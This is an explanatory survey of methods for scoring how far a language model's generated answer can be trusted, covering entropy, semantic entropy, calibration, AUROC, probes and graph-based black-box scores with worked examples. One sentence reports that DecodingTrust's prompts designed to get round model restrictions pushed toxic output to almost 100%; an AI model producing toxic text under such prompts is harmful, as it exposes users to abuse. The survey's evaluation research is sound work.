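# Judging Whether a Language Model's Response Can Be Trusted

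## What it means to trust a generated response, and why this is hard to measure

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Researchers call writing answers, summaries and essays this way natural language generation (NLG), as distinct from choosing a label from a fixed list. LLMs produce true and false statements in the same fluent prose. In *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models*, Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini for the best cookbook by Jamie Feldman, who probably does not exist. The model named a title that they could not find online. When they asked the model about its confidence, it apologized and named a second title, a real book by a different author. A reader could not have judged the accuracy of either reply from its wording.

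The trustworthiness of a response is how far a reader should rely on that particular text. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023) called gauging it an open challenge in *Generating with Confidence*. Work on the problem is now called uncertainty quantification (UQ), which covers any method that turns a model's behaviour into a score for how much to rely on its output. By November 2026, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) had catalogued more than a hundred such methods in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, which still opens by describing the question of trustworthiness as critical for safe use.

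A separate literature uses "trustworthiness" for a much broader property of whole models. *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) scored GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on toxicity, stereotype bias, fairness, privacy, machine ethics and three kinds of robustness (to adversarial wording, to unfamiliar inputs and to misleading examples in the prompt). *TrustLLM* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 models on more than 30 datasets covering truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics; it also counts transparency and accountability as dimensions, but did not benchmark them. Such suites help a buyer choose a model, but they are less suited to inspecting a single response because they report one aggregate per dimension, as *Calibrating Trustworthiness* (Coscia, Duwal and colleagues, 2026) notes. GPT-4 was the best model at recognising stereotypes in *TrustLLM*, with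 an overall accuracy of 65%, but a reader cannot tell from that figure whether a particular answer is correct. The average also depends on the prompts used. In *DecodingTrust*, the probability of toxic output stayed below 32% on ordinary prompts and rose to almost 100% on prompts designed to get round the models' restrictions.

### How a model writes, and what temperature does

An LLM works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt x and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A decoding rule picks one, the program appends it, and the cycle starts again. The probability of a whole response s is therefore a product:

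p(s | x) = p(s₁ | x) × p(s₂ | s₁, x) × p(s₃ | s₁, s₂, x) × …

The simplest decoding rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token. Sampling instead picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so a token with probability 0.3 comes up about three times in ten. Because of sampling, the same question can get different answers on different runs, and many UQ methods rely on that variation.

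A setting called temperature, τ, controls how evenly the sampling spreads across tokens. The program raises each token's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. If three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, these become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at τ = 0.5, and 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at τ = 2. As τ approaches 0, the top token's probability approaches 1 and sampling becomes greedy decoding. For a high temperature, the lecture notes *Text Generation* (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) include a sample from the model Mistral-7B at τ = 3, which starts with a professor on a cell phone and becomes nonsense within two sentences.

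The spread of a model's answers depends partly on the temperature the operator chose. At temperature 0, every run gives the same text, so a score based on disagreement between runs has nothing to measure. Lin, Trivedi and Sun acknowledge this limitation in their own methods.

### Uncertainty belongs to the question, confidence to the answer

Uncertainty, written U(x), describes how widely the model's possible responses to a question x spread. Confidence, written C(x, s), is a score for one particular response s, higher when that response is more likely to be right. Everyday speech treats the two as opposites, and an example shows why that is not quite good enough. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia ten times and gets Canberra seven times, Sydney twice and Melbourne once. The question has a single uncertainty. A standard measure of it is entropy,

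U(x) = −Σₛ p(s | x) log p(s | x),

which is 0 when every run gives the same response and grows as the probability spreads out. With these frequencies and logarithms to base 2 it comes to 1.16 bits. Confidence differs from answer to answer. If one takes the simplest score, the probability of the response itself, it is 0.7 for Canberra, 0.2 for Sydney and 0.1 for Melbourne. A reader who has received "Sydney" needs the 0.2, because the 1.16 bits attach equally to the right answer and to both wrong ones.

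Shorinwa and colleagues treat the terms as mostly interchangeable and report that many researchers do the same. Liang and colleagues distinguish them because of a difference in how they can be tested. A response is either correct or not, so data can show that a confidence score is wrong, but there is no true value to compare a spread with.

Some of the spread is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from the question. In an example from Lin, Trivedi and Sun, a model asked in 2023 when the Philadelphia Eagles last won the Super Bowl could reasonably answer 2017 or 2018, because the game took place in February 2018 but belonged to the 2017 season. The rest is epistemic, meaning that it comes from missing knowledge that more training could supply. For example, GPT-4o mini answered 6 when Shorinwa and colleagues asked for the seventh decimal digit of √2, which is 5. Most methods measure only the total,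 so a user can't tell from a high U(x) alone whether to rephrase the question or look the answer up elsewhere.

### Why methods from classification do not carry over

Trust is easy to measure for a classifier, such as a program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs, because classification has three properties that free text lacks. The classifier outputs a probability for each label, the entropy over ten labels has only ten terms, and a prediction is correct when it equals the true label.

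Entropy is impractical to compute exactly because the formula sums over all possible responses. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a realistic round figure for a current model, there are (10⁵)²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token answers. Nearly all of them are gibberish with negligible probability, but even if only ten tokens were plausible at each step, 10²⁰ answers would remain, and scoring them at a million per second would take about three million years. Practical methods instead estimate the entropy from a handful of sampled responses or from the token probabilities along a single response.

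Different wordings can also share a meaning. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". Suppose a model produces these with probabilities 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. Every run gives the same correct answer, yet the entropy over the strings is 1.56 bits, which is higher than in the Australian example, where three runs in ten were wrong. The probability of a response is no more reliable as a confidence score, because it tends to fall as the response gets longer. If every token has probability 0.95, a one-token answer scores 0.95 and a 20-token sentence scores 0.36, though the sentence may be just as true.

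Both formulas also take token probabilities as input. Many commercial models offer only black-box access, where users see the text but not the token probabilities or the model's internal states. Users can approximate p(s | x) by asking the same question repeatedly, but they pay for every run. Downloadable models give access to token probabilities and internal states, but many are too large for most people to run.

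Correctness is also hard to define for many responses. A letter of condolence has no reference answer, and two competent readers may disagree about whether a business plan is reliable. A long factual answer may contain nine correct statements and one wrong one, so researchers split such answers into claims, each a single checkable statement, and score each claim separately. Most experiments avoid these problems by using short factual questions with reference answers, such as the name of a capital city. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* that most reference answers in the question-answering datasets they examined were only one or two words long. The evidence on confidence scores therefore comes largely from quiz questions, which differ from the requests for advice and analysis that people bring to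 LLMs.

### How to test a confidence score

An experimenter collects responses to many questions, scores each one, and checks whether the scores correlate with a property readers care about. Liang and colleagues find that this property is nearly always correctness. A few studies instead examine whether the response follows from documents in the prompt, whether the question has a valid answer, or whether the model's stated confidence agrees with its other signals. A score that predicts correctness may not predict these other properties.

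A grader is the person or automatic procedure that labels each response right or wrong. Word-overlap graders such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words, or short runs of words, that a response shares with the reference answer, and the experimenter sets a cut-off above which the response counts as right. An LLM judge is a second language model that reads the question, the response and usually a reference answer, then labels the response right or wrong. Both kinds of automatic grader make mistakes, which can favour one scoring method over another.

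Once the answers are labelled, most evaluations use three measures. In the example here, five answers have confidence 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, and the third and fifth are wrong.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and frequency: of the answers that carry 80% confidence, 80% are right. In symbols, Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p for every confidence level p, where Y is 1 for a right answer. Since no experiment has enough answers at every exact level, researchers sort them into bins and average the gaps. The expected calibration error, in the form that *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) gives, is

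ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|,

where N is the number of answers, |Bₘ| the number in bin m, and acc and conf the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. Two bins split at 0.5 put the first four answers together, with average confidence 0.75 and accuracy 0.75, a gap of zero. The fifth sits alone with a gap of 0.4 and a weight of one fifth, so the error is 0.08. With ten bins every answer sits alone and the error jumps to 0.36. Five answers exaggerate the effect, but it does not vanish in real experiments: Lin, Lan and colleagues warn that the choice of bins can change which method comes out ahead.

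They also point out that good calibration can be useless. Giving all five answers a score of 0.6 would make the calibration error exactly 0, because three of the five are right, but it would not help anyone pick out the two wrong ones. The ability to rank right answers above wrong ones is called discrimination. Its usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a random right answer gets a higher confidence than a random wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the example with its original scores, the three right answers and two wrong ones form six pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of them, and in the sixth it has 0.6 while the wrong answer has 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

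AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. Halving every confidence in the example leaves it at 5/6 but raises the two-bin calibration error from 0.08 to 0.26. The two measures can also diverge in practice. One score in *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable a response's tokens were on average. In one set of results, it had an AUROC of 0.71 and a calibration error of 0.74. Such a high calibration error deserves some suspicion, because many raw scores are not probabilities. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence*, for instance, rescales its scores so that the most uncertain response in a batch gets confidence 0 and the least uncertain gets 1, regardless of how many are right. An experimenter with enough labelled answers can recalibrate such scores afterwards, but rescaling cannot fix a bad order. This is a reasonable argument for testing the order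 first, as Lin, Trivedi and Sun do.

Both measures describe sets of answers. If a response has a well-calibrated confidence of 0.8, about eight in ten answers with that score have been right. That rate is a guide to the response only if the reader's question resembles the ones in the test.

AUROC also doesn't measure how often a model is wrong. A model that is right 99% of the time can have the same AUROC as one that is right half the time. The accuracy-rejection curve does account for the error rate. It assumes that the system can abstain, either by declining to answer or by withholding an answer whose confidence is too low, and it plots the accuracy of the remaining answers as the confidence threshold rises.

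| Answers kept | Just dropped | Right among those kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | 3 | 60% |
| 4 | 0.4 (wrong) | 3 | 75% |
| 3 | 0.6 (right) | 2 | 67% |
| 2 | 0.7 (wrong) | 2 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.8 (right) | 1 | 100% |

The dip at three answers comes from the same misordered pair that lowered the score's AUROC by a sixth. Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it. Here, the average height of the five points is 0.80, compared with 0.87 for a perfect ordering and 0.60 for dropping answers at random. The curve also shows that the system reaches full accuracy only after withholding three answers, one of which was right.

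If the wrong answers are instead the ones at 0.9 and 0.4, the one at 0.9 is a confident error, meaning a wrong answer that the model gives consistently or with high confidence. AUROC drops to 0.5, and accuracy runs 60%, 75%, 67%, 50% and 0% as the threshold rises. After the first step, each more cautious threshold lets through a less accurate set of answers.

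## Semantic entropy: measuring disagreement between meanings

### Entropy over strings

Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, estimated entropy from sampled outputs in machine translation and speech recognition. Their simplest estimate averages over S sampled outputs:

H(x) ≈ −(1/S) Σₛ (1/Lₛ) ln p(s | x),

where Lₛ is the number of tokens in output s. With natural logarithms the result is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. They took p from an ensemble, which is a set of separately trained models whose predictions they averaged, but the formula works with a single LLM too.

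Dividing by Lₛ is called length normalisation. It offsets the fall in probability as a response gets longer. If every token has probability 0.95, a one-token answer and a 20-token sentence both contribute 0.05. The correction is justified only if long answers are no more uncertain than short ones, which is sometimes false. It can also hide real uncertainty. If a model assigns high probability to every word in "The capital of Australia is Sydney" except the last, the division averages the uncertainty about "Sydney" over the whole sentence and makes it look smaller.

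Length normalisation doesn't solve the paraphrase problem either. The three wordings of "Paris" in the previous section had an entropy of 1.56 bits, or 1.08 nats. If they are one, three and six tokens long, normalisation lowers this only to 0.55 nats, even though the model gives the same answer every time.

### Grouping answers by meaning

In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) proposed calculating entropy over meanings instead of strings, and called this semantic entropy.

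1. Sample several answers to the same question, usually ten.
2. Test pairs of answers for entailment, which means that one implies the other. A natural language inference (NLI) model does this. It is a classifier that labels a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral.
3. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other.
4. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group.
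5. Take the entropy over the groups.

In symbols, the probability of a meaning c is p(c | x) = Σ p(s | x), summed over the answers s in group c, and the semantic entropy is

SE(x) = −Σ_c p(c | x) ln p(c | x).

Kuhn and colleagues used an NLI model called DeBERTa-large, which is much smaller than most LLMs. They put the question before each answer because "Paris" on its own doesn't imply anything about capitals. The program compares each new answer only with the first member of each existing group, so ten answers need nine comparisons if they all agree and 45 if they all differ.

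The sample rarely contains every possible meaning, so step 5 needs an approximation. The 2023 version averages −ln p(c | x) over the groups it finds. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) first rescales the group probabilities to sum to 1 and then applies the formula. It also introduces a "discrete" variant that ignores token probabilities and sets p(c | x) to the share of sampled answers in group c. This variant needs only black-box access and did about as well in the paper's experiments.

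Suppose a model gives ten differently worded answers when asked for the capital of France. Six mean Paris, three mean Lyon and one means Marseille. Over strings, each answer has a share of one tenth and the entropy is ln 10 = 2.30 nats, the highest value that ten samples can produce. Over meanings it is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats.

More than half of the apparent uncertainty came from differences in wording. The semantic entropy would be 0 if all ten answers had meant Paris, but also if all ten had meant Lyon, in which case every answer would be wrong. A better NLI model or a larger sample would not reveal that error, because the formula uses only the sizes of the groups.

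Semantic entropy measures the model's uncertainty about a question, so it scores the question, not a particular answer. To test it, both research teams generated and graded one main answer per question, then checked whether semantic entropy predicted the grade.

### What the two papers found

Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT, a family of models from 2022, on about 8,000 questions from each of two datasets. The model had to answer TriviaQA's trivia questions from memory, while CoQA asks conversational questions about a paragraph that the model can read. With the largest model they tested, at 30 billion parameters, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Length-normalised entropy over strings scored 0.80 and 0.75, so grouping by meaning added only 0.03 and 0.02. Counting the distinct meanings gave 0.79 and 0.66. On TriviaQA, ten samples contained 3.9 meanings on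 average when the main answer was wrong and 1.9 when it was right.

The gap is much wider in the *Nature* paper. Farquhar and colleagues tested six models (three sizes of LLaMA 2 Chat, two of Falcon Instruct, and Mistral 7B Instruct) on five datasets covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and elementary maths problems. The AUROCs below are averages over the 30 combinations of model and dataset.

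| Method | What it uses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Ten answers, grouped by meaning | 0.790 |
| P(True) | The probability the model gives to its answer being true, after seeing its other samples | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | Length-normalised probabilities of the sampled strings | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | A classifier trained on the model's internal state to predict correctness | 0.687 |

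An AUROC of 0.79 means that, given a right and a wrong answer, the score puts them in the wrong order about one time in five. The AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across the three model families. Embedding regression did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset, a problem semantic entropy avoids because it needs no training questions.

Two differences between the experiments probably explain why semantic entropy's advantage over string entropy grew from about 0.02 to 0.10. Farquhar and colleagues asked for full sentences, which leave more room for paraphrase than the short phrases of TriviaQA. They also sampled at temperature 1, where Kuhn and colleagues had found that string entropy performs worse than at 0.5. The improvement appears in both papers, but its size depends on the experimental setup.

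### Confabulation: errors that change from run to run

People now use "hallucination" for almost any fluent output that is false or unsupported. Farquhar and colleagues studied a narrower class, which they called confabulations. These are claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change the answer. In their example, a model was asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. Given identical instructions, it sometimes named the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D.

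This definition excludes systematic failures of reasoning, false beliefs that a model picked up from its training data and repeats consistently, and falsehoods that it produces because they earn a reward. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a cause in its definition, describing confabulation as answering without enough knowledge, which leads to arbitrary or inconsistent answers.

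If confabulations are errors that vary between runs, a measure of variation between runs will find many of them almost by definition. It is harder to tell what share of a model's errors are confabulations, and the experiments didn't measure this directly because their labels only separated right answers from wrong ones. Farquhar and colleagues argue that their AUROC understates how well the method detects confabulations, since the test also included errors the method wasn't meant to catch. They also infer that confabulations are a major category of error, because semantic entropy outperformed methods that can detect other kinds. This is decent evidence about those models on those datasets, but the mix of errors could be very different for a model that has learned more misconceptions, or on a test that asks about them.

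### Wrong groups, temperature and sample size

The method depends on the NLI model to group answers correctly. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of its judgements by hand for each dataset and found that about 93% were right on TriviaQA and 95% on CoQA. At 93% accuracy, nine comparisons would all be right only about half the time if the errors were independent. The errors probably aren't independent, since they tend to concentrate on difficult pairs, and most single errors have a limited effect on the score. For example, when all ten answers agree, wrongly separating one raises the discrete score from 0 to 0.33 nats.

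Some errors come from the grouping rule. When Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, LLaMA 2 sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the two-way test put the answers in separate groups and wrongly flagged a confabulation. In an experiment with shorter answers, they used a looser rule, which accepts entailment in one direction as long as neither answer contradicts the other. That rule would merge these two dates, but it would also merge a vague answer with a precise one when the reader needs the precision, so the right rule depends on the question.

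Higher temperatures produce more varied answers, which reveal more of the possible meanings, but also worse ones. Kuhn and colleagues got their best results on both datasets at a temperature of 0.5. At 1.5, many of the CoQA answers were nonsensical strings of words from the paragraph, and the NLI model's accuracy fell to 61%. Semantic entropy did worse there than length-normalised string entropy. But Farquhar and colleagues report that the method wasn't particularly sensitive to how they sampled. They drew answers at temperature 1 but excluded the least likely tokens at each step, which probably removed much of the nonsense.

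Kuhn and colleagues tried up to 20 samples and saw no significant gain beyond ten. Small samples still bias the discrete variant, because it assigns no probability to meanings that haven't appeared yet. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) borrows a remedy from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they have missed. The first step is to estimate coverage, the share of the total probability that belongs to meanings already seen. A standard estimate is 1 − f/n, where f is the number of meanings that occur exactly once among n samples. In the French example only Marseille occurs once, so coverage is 0.9. With this coverage, the Chao-Shen estimator, one of those the paper builds on, raises the entropy from 0.90 to about 1.06 nats. If all ten answers agree, no meaning occurs exactly once, so coverage is 1 and the corrected entropy stays at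 0.

### Cheaper substitutes

Generating ten samples takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating one answer, which is a serious obstacle for a service that handles millions of questions. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) presents a Bayesian estimator that matched the performance of earlier ones with 41% fewer samples on average. Other methods avoid repeated sampling altogether.

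In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) predicted semantic entropy from the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text. For each training question, they stored a hidden state from one answer, then sampled ten more answers and used them to label the question as high or low in semantic entropy. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers, to predict the label. Training doesn't require reference answers. At test time the probe needs only one answer, and a version that uses the hidden state at the last token of the question can run before the model has generated any answer.

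The probes predicted whether semantic entropy was high or low with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. One experiment suggests that they did more than recognise types of question. Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question, which raised its accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered its average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although it had not been trained on questions with passages.

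An alternative to entropy probes is a probe trained directly on whether answers are right. The two kinds did about equally well on datasets they had been trained on, but on new datasets the entropy probes scored 2 to 10 AUROC points higher, depending on the model. Entropy probes still scored lower than semantic entropy computed from ten samples, and they need the model's hidden states, which black-box access doesn't provide.

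Cao, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models*, need neither extra samples nor a trained probe. Their method groups individual tokens in place of whole answers. Every LLM stores an embedding for each token, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for tokens with similar uses. The researchers sort the whole vocabulary into clusters of similar embeddings once, in advance. When the model writes an answer, the program adds up at each step the probabilities of all tokens in the same cluster as the chosen one. It also includes any token that matches the beginning of the text that follows, such as "tele" when the model goes on to write "television". The uncertainty score is

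S(x, s) = 1 − p̂₁ × p̂₂ × … × p̂ₙ,

where p̂ᵢ is the summed probability at step i. If "TV" has probability 0.5 and "television" 0.4, the ordinary probability of the token "TV" is 0.5, but p̂ is 0.9. Unlike semantic entropy, this score belongs to one particular answer, and 1 − S is a confidence.

On six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the method reached AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.90 on TriviaQA, 0.77 to 0.83 on Natural Questions and 0.72 to 0.77 on WebQuestions. Cao and colleagues describe this as comparable to the best existing methods. The method added 98% less computing time than an earlier single-answer method that relies on an NLI model. Most of the performance comes from the plain probability of the answer, which alone scored 0.86 to 0.89 on TriviaQA. Clustering helped more on Natural Questions, where it raised the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B from 0.77 to 0.83.

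The method needs token probabilities and embeddings, so it doesn't work with black-box access. Words with several meanings can end up in the wrong cluster, because each token has the same embedding in every context. The method also merges alternatives only one token at a time, so it can't group "Paris" with "The capital of France is Paris", which begins with an unrelated token. This could be a serious problem for full-sentence answers, though it matters little for answers of one or two words.

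### Results on newer models

Semantic entropy has done less well in recent tests. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang et al., 2026) compared 16 methods on 17 datasets under identical conditions. The table gives average AUROCs on question answering for semantic entropy, a semantic entropy probe, and perplexity, which uses only the token probabilities of one answer.

| Model | Semantic entropy | Perplexity | Probe |
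|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

Perplexity beat semantic entropy on all four models with a fraction of the compute. *BEACON* (2026) reports a similar figure for semantic entropy on its own benchmark, 0.595, compared with 0.825 for a combination of 31 measures that includes semantic entropy.

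Some of the decline must come from the test conditions. Li and colleagues drew five samples instead of the ten used in the earlier papers, and their average includes multiple-choice questions, which allow few different meanings. The probe's results also call for caution, because a classifier trained to imitate semantic entropy shouldn't beat it by 0.18, as it did on Llama-3.1-8B. Perhaps five samples gave a noisy score that the probe smoothed out, or the probe learned other signs of difficulty in the datasets.

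Newer models may also vary their answers less. Developers train a base model to predict text, then post-train it to follow instructions and suit human preferences. In *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026), the base version of Qwen3-14B gave ten answers with the same meaning on 1% of questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions. The post-trained version did so on 28.5%. In a larger run on all 790 TruthfulQA questions, the share was 40%. Semantic entropy is zero whenever all ten answers have the same meaning, so its AUROC on those questions is exactly 0.5. Token entropy, which measures how evenly the model spread its probability over possible next tokens in a single answer, reached 0.60 on the same questions.

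Raising the temperature to 1.5 lowered the share of single-meaning questions only to 38%, and Liu found that going from three samples to ten reduced it from 46% to 40%. But the share differs greatly between models: it was 5.5% for LLaMA-3.2-3B and 0.5% for Tulu-3, another post-trained model. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) finds that the training recipe also matters. Two of the three recipes it compares sharply reduced the variety of meanings, and on maths problems 16 samples had hardly more variety than one. The third recipe, which applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, kept at least 71% of the original variety.

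Post-training can't be the whole explanation, because the LLaMA 2 Chat models in the *Nature* paper had also been post-trained, and semantic entropy worked well on them. A model that knows an answer ought to repeat it, so a high share of single-meaning questions is a problem only if the repeated answers are often wrong. Before relying on semantic entropy, a developer can sample ten answers to each of a few hundred typical questions and have someone check the answers wherever all ten have the same meaning. The error rate among these answers is the rate that remains even at the strictest threshold.

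## Scoring a model from its text alone: the 2023 black-box study

The original version of semantic entropy needed token probabilities. In 2023, Lin, Trivedi and Sun set out to score responses using only their text, which is all that many commercial models provide.

Lin and colleagues saw other gaps in the research too. Some studies of question answering had used multiple choice so that they could apply methods from classification, but this left free text unexamined. Asking a model for its own confidence took substantial resources, and the results were hard to generalise to other models. Methods designed for free text, including semantic entropy, mostly scored the question, so Lin and colleagues also looked for a confidence score for each answer. They had in mind selective generation, in which a system abstains when confidence is low or passes the answer to a person to check, for example on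 medical or legal questions.

### Comparing answers in pairs

The method samples m answers to one question, measures the similarity of every pair, and calculates scores from those similarities. Lin and colleagues tried three similarity measures, each ranging from 0 to 1.

Jaccard similarity treats each answer as a set of words and divides the number of words two answers share by the number of distinct words across both. "By foot" and "on foot" share one word out of three, so their similarity is 0.33. "Walking" has a similarity of 0 with both, although it means the same. The measure also handles negation badly, because "the shop is open" and "the shop is not open" score 0.8.

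The other two measures use the same kind of NLI model as semantic entropy, but they keep its probabilities instead of using them to decide whether two answers belong in the same group. One is the probability that the first answer entails the second. The other is 1 minus the probability that the answers contradict each other. Both can depend on the order of the answers, so the method averages the scores from both orders.

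Keeping the probabilities helps with partial matches. If the question is which city Zeus was the patron god of, "Olympia" and "Greece" are neither equivalent nor unrelated. Strict grouping also assumes that if answer A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C, but an NLI model's judgements don't always satisfy this.

The choice between entailment and non-contradiction matters most for questions that invite explanations. One CoQA question was why the plague that struck Athens was so devastating. The ten sampled answers included "There's no cure", "a large flock of birds" and "Soldiers returning from battle". Hardly any contradict each other, so the non-contradiction measure assigned low uncertainty to a set of mostly useless answers. Few entail each other either, so the entailment measure assigned high uncertainty.

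### Scores from a graph

The similarities define a graph, a set of points joined by weighted lines. Each answer is a point, and the weight w of a line is the similarity of the two answers it joins. Suppose a model gives three answers. The first two have a similarity of 0.9, the third has a similarity of 0.1 with each of them, and every answer has a similarity of 1 with itself. In matrix form,

W =
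[1.0  0.9  0.1]
[0.9  1.0  0.1]
[0.1  0.1  1.0]

The degree d of an answer is the sum of its row. The degrees here are 2.0, 2.0 and 1.2. Dividing by the number of answers gives a confidence for each one:

C_Deg(x, sⱼ) = dⱼ / m,

which is 0.67, 0.67 and 0.40. The corresponding uncertainty is the average dissimilarity over all pairs, including each answer paired with itself:

U_Deg(x) = (m² − Σⱼ dⱼ) / m² = (9 − 5.2) / 9 = 0.42.

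A second uncertainty score estimates how many meanings the answers contain. It uses the normalised graph Laplacian,

L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2),

where I is the identity matrix and D has the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. An eigenvalue of L is a number λ for which some non-zero vector u, called an eigenvector, satisfies Lu = λu. By a standard theorem, the number of eigenvalues equal to 0 is the number of separate pieces in the graph. If every similarity were either 0 or 1, with all equivalent answers joined, this would be the number of distinct meanings. With intermediate similarities the graph usually has a single piece, but an eigenvalue close to 0 indicates a part that is almost separate. The score therefore gives each eigenvalue more weight the closer it is to 0:

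U_EigV(x) = Σₖ max(0, 1 − λₖ).

In the example the eigenvalues are 0, 0.22 and 0.95, so the score is 1 + 0.78 + 0.05 = 1.83, or slightly fewer than two meanings. When no eigenvalue exceeds 1, as here, the score also equals the sum of 1/dⱼ, which is 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1.2 = 1.83. Each answer counts for less when others resemble it. Ten identical answers count for a tenth each and score 1 in total, while ten unrelated answers score 10. In real data, ten answers naming the rock group of Dave Gilmore and Roger Waters scored slightly above 2, and ten answers about what killed the singer Kathleen Ferrier scored almost 6.

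The third approach, eccentricity, places the answers on a map. It takes the eigenvectors that belong to the smallest eigenvalues and uses their j-th entries as the coordinates of answer j, which puts similar answers close together. If v′ⱼ is the position of answer j relative to the average position, then

C_Ecc(x, sⱼ) = −‖v′ⱼ‖ and U_Ecc(x) = √(Σⱼ ‖v′ⱼ‖²),

where ‖v′ⱼ‖ is the distance from the centre. Lin and colleagues kept the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues fell below a cut-off, which they chose from values between 0.4 and 0.9. Any cut-off in that range keeps two eigenvectors in the example.

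| Score | What it rates | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Degree uncertainty | The question | 0.42 |
| Eigenvalue score | The question | 1.83 |
| Eccentricity uncertainty | The question | 1.00 |
| Degree confidence | Each answer | 0.67, 0.67, 0.40 |
| Eccentricity confidence | Each answer | −0.41, −0.41, −0.82 |

Because none of these scores is a probability that the answer is right, Lin and colleagues converted them into probabilities. They sorted answers to 1,000 labelled questions into 15 bins by score and replaced each score with the accuracy of its bin. For LLaMA's answers to TriviaQA, the converted eccentricity scores differed from the actual accuracy on other questions by an average of 0.026.

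### The selective-answering experiment

Lin and colleagues tested OPT, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and GPT-3.5 on 7,983 questions from CoQA, 9,960 from TriviaQA and 3,610 from Natural Questions, a harder set that the models also had to answer from memory. Each model answered every question 20 times. GPT-3.5, acting as the LLM judge, then rated each answer from 0 to 100, and answers rated above 70 counted as correct. The researchers checked 99 of its verdicts per dataset by hand and agreed with 98% on TriviaQA, 96% on Natural Questions and 91% on CoQA, or about 95% overall.

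The table shows the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, in per cent, when an uncertainty score decides which questions to drop first. Random rejection gives the model's average accuracy. The last column is the highest value any ranking of the questions could reach. The degree score uses entailment, and "meanings" is the number of groups an NLI model forms. Semantic entropy has no figures for GPT-3.5 because that model returned only text.

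| Model and dataset | Random | Meanings | Semantic entropy | Degree | Perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, TriviaQA | 61.2 | 78.8 | 79.2 | 85.3 | 87.0 |
| LLaMA, CoQA | 62.5 | 67.6 | 78.8 | 81.5 | 86.3 |
| LLaMA, Natural Questions | 23.6 | 28.2 | 36.0 | 41.1 | 47.7 |
| LLaMA 2, TriviaQA | 76.2 | 91.4 | 94.0 | 93.1 | 96.5 |
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 87.4 | 93.2 | – | 95.0 | 99.1 |
| GPT-3.5, CoQA | 79.8 | 80.7 | – | 88.6 | 97.5 |
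| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | 62.7 | 68.9 | – | 74.4 | 90.7 |

For LLaMA on TriviaQA, the degree score achieved 93% of the possible improvement over random rejection, compared with 70% for semantic entropy. P(True), which relies on the model's own judgement of its answers, scored only 65.0. Keeping the half of the questions with the lowest degree uncertainty raised accuracy from 62% to around 90%. That is a large gain for a method that uses only text, but it left half the questions unanswered.

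The improvement was smaller for GPT-3.5, the strongest model. The degree score achieved 65% of the possible gain on TriviaQA, 50% on CoQA and 42% on Natural Questions, compared with 93%, 80% and 73% for LLaMA. GPT-3.5 made fewer mistakes, but disagreement between its answers predicted them less well.

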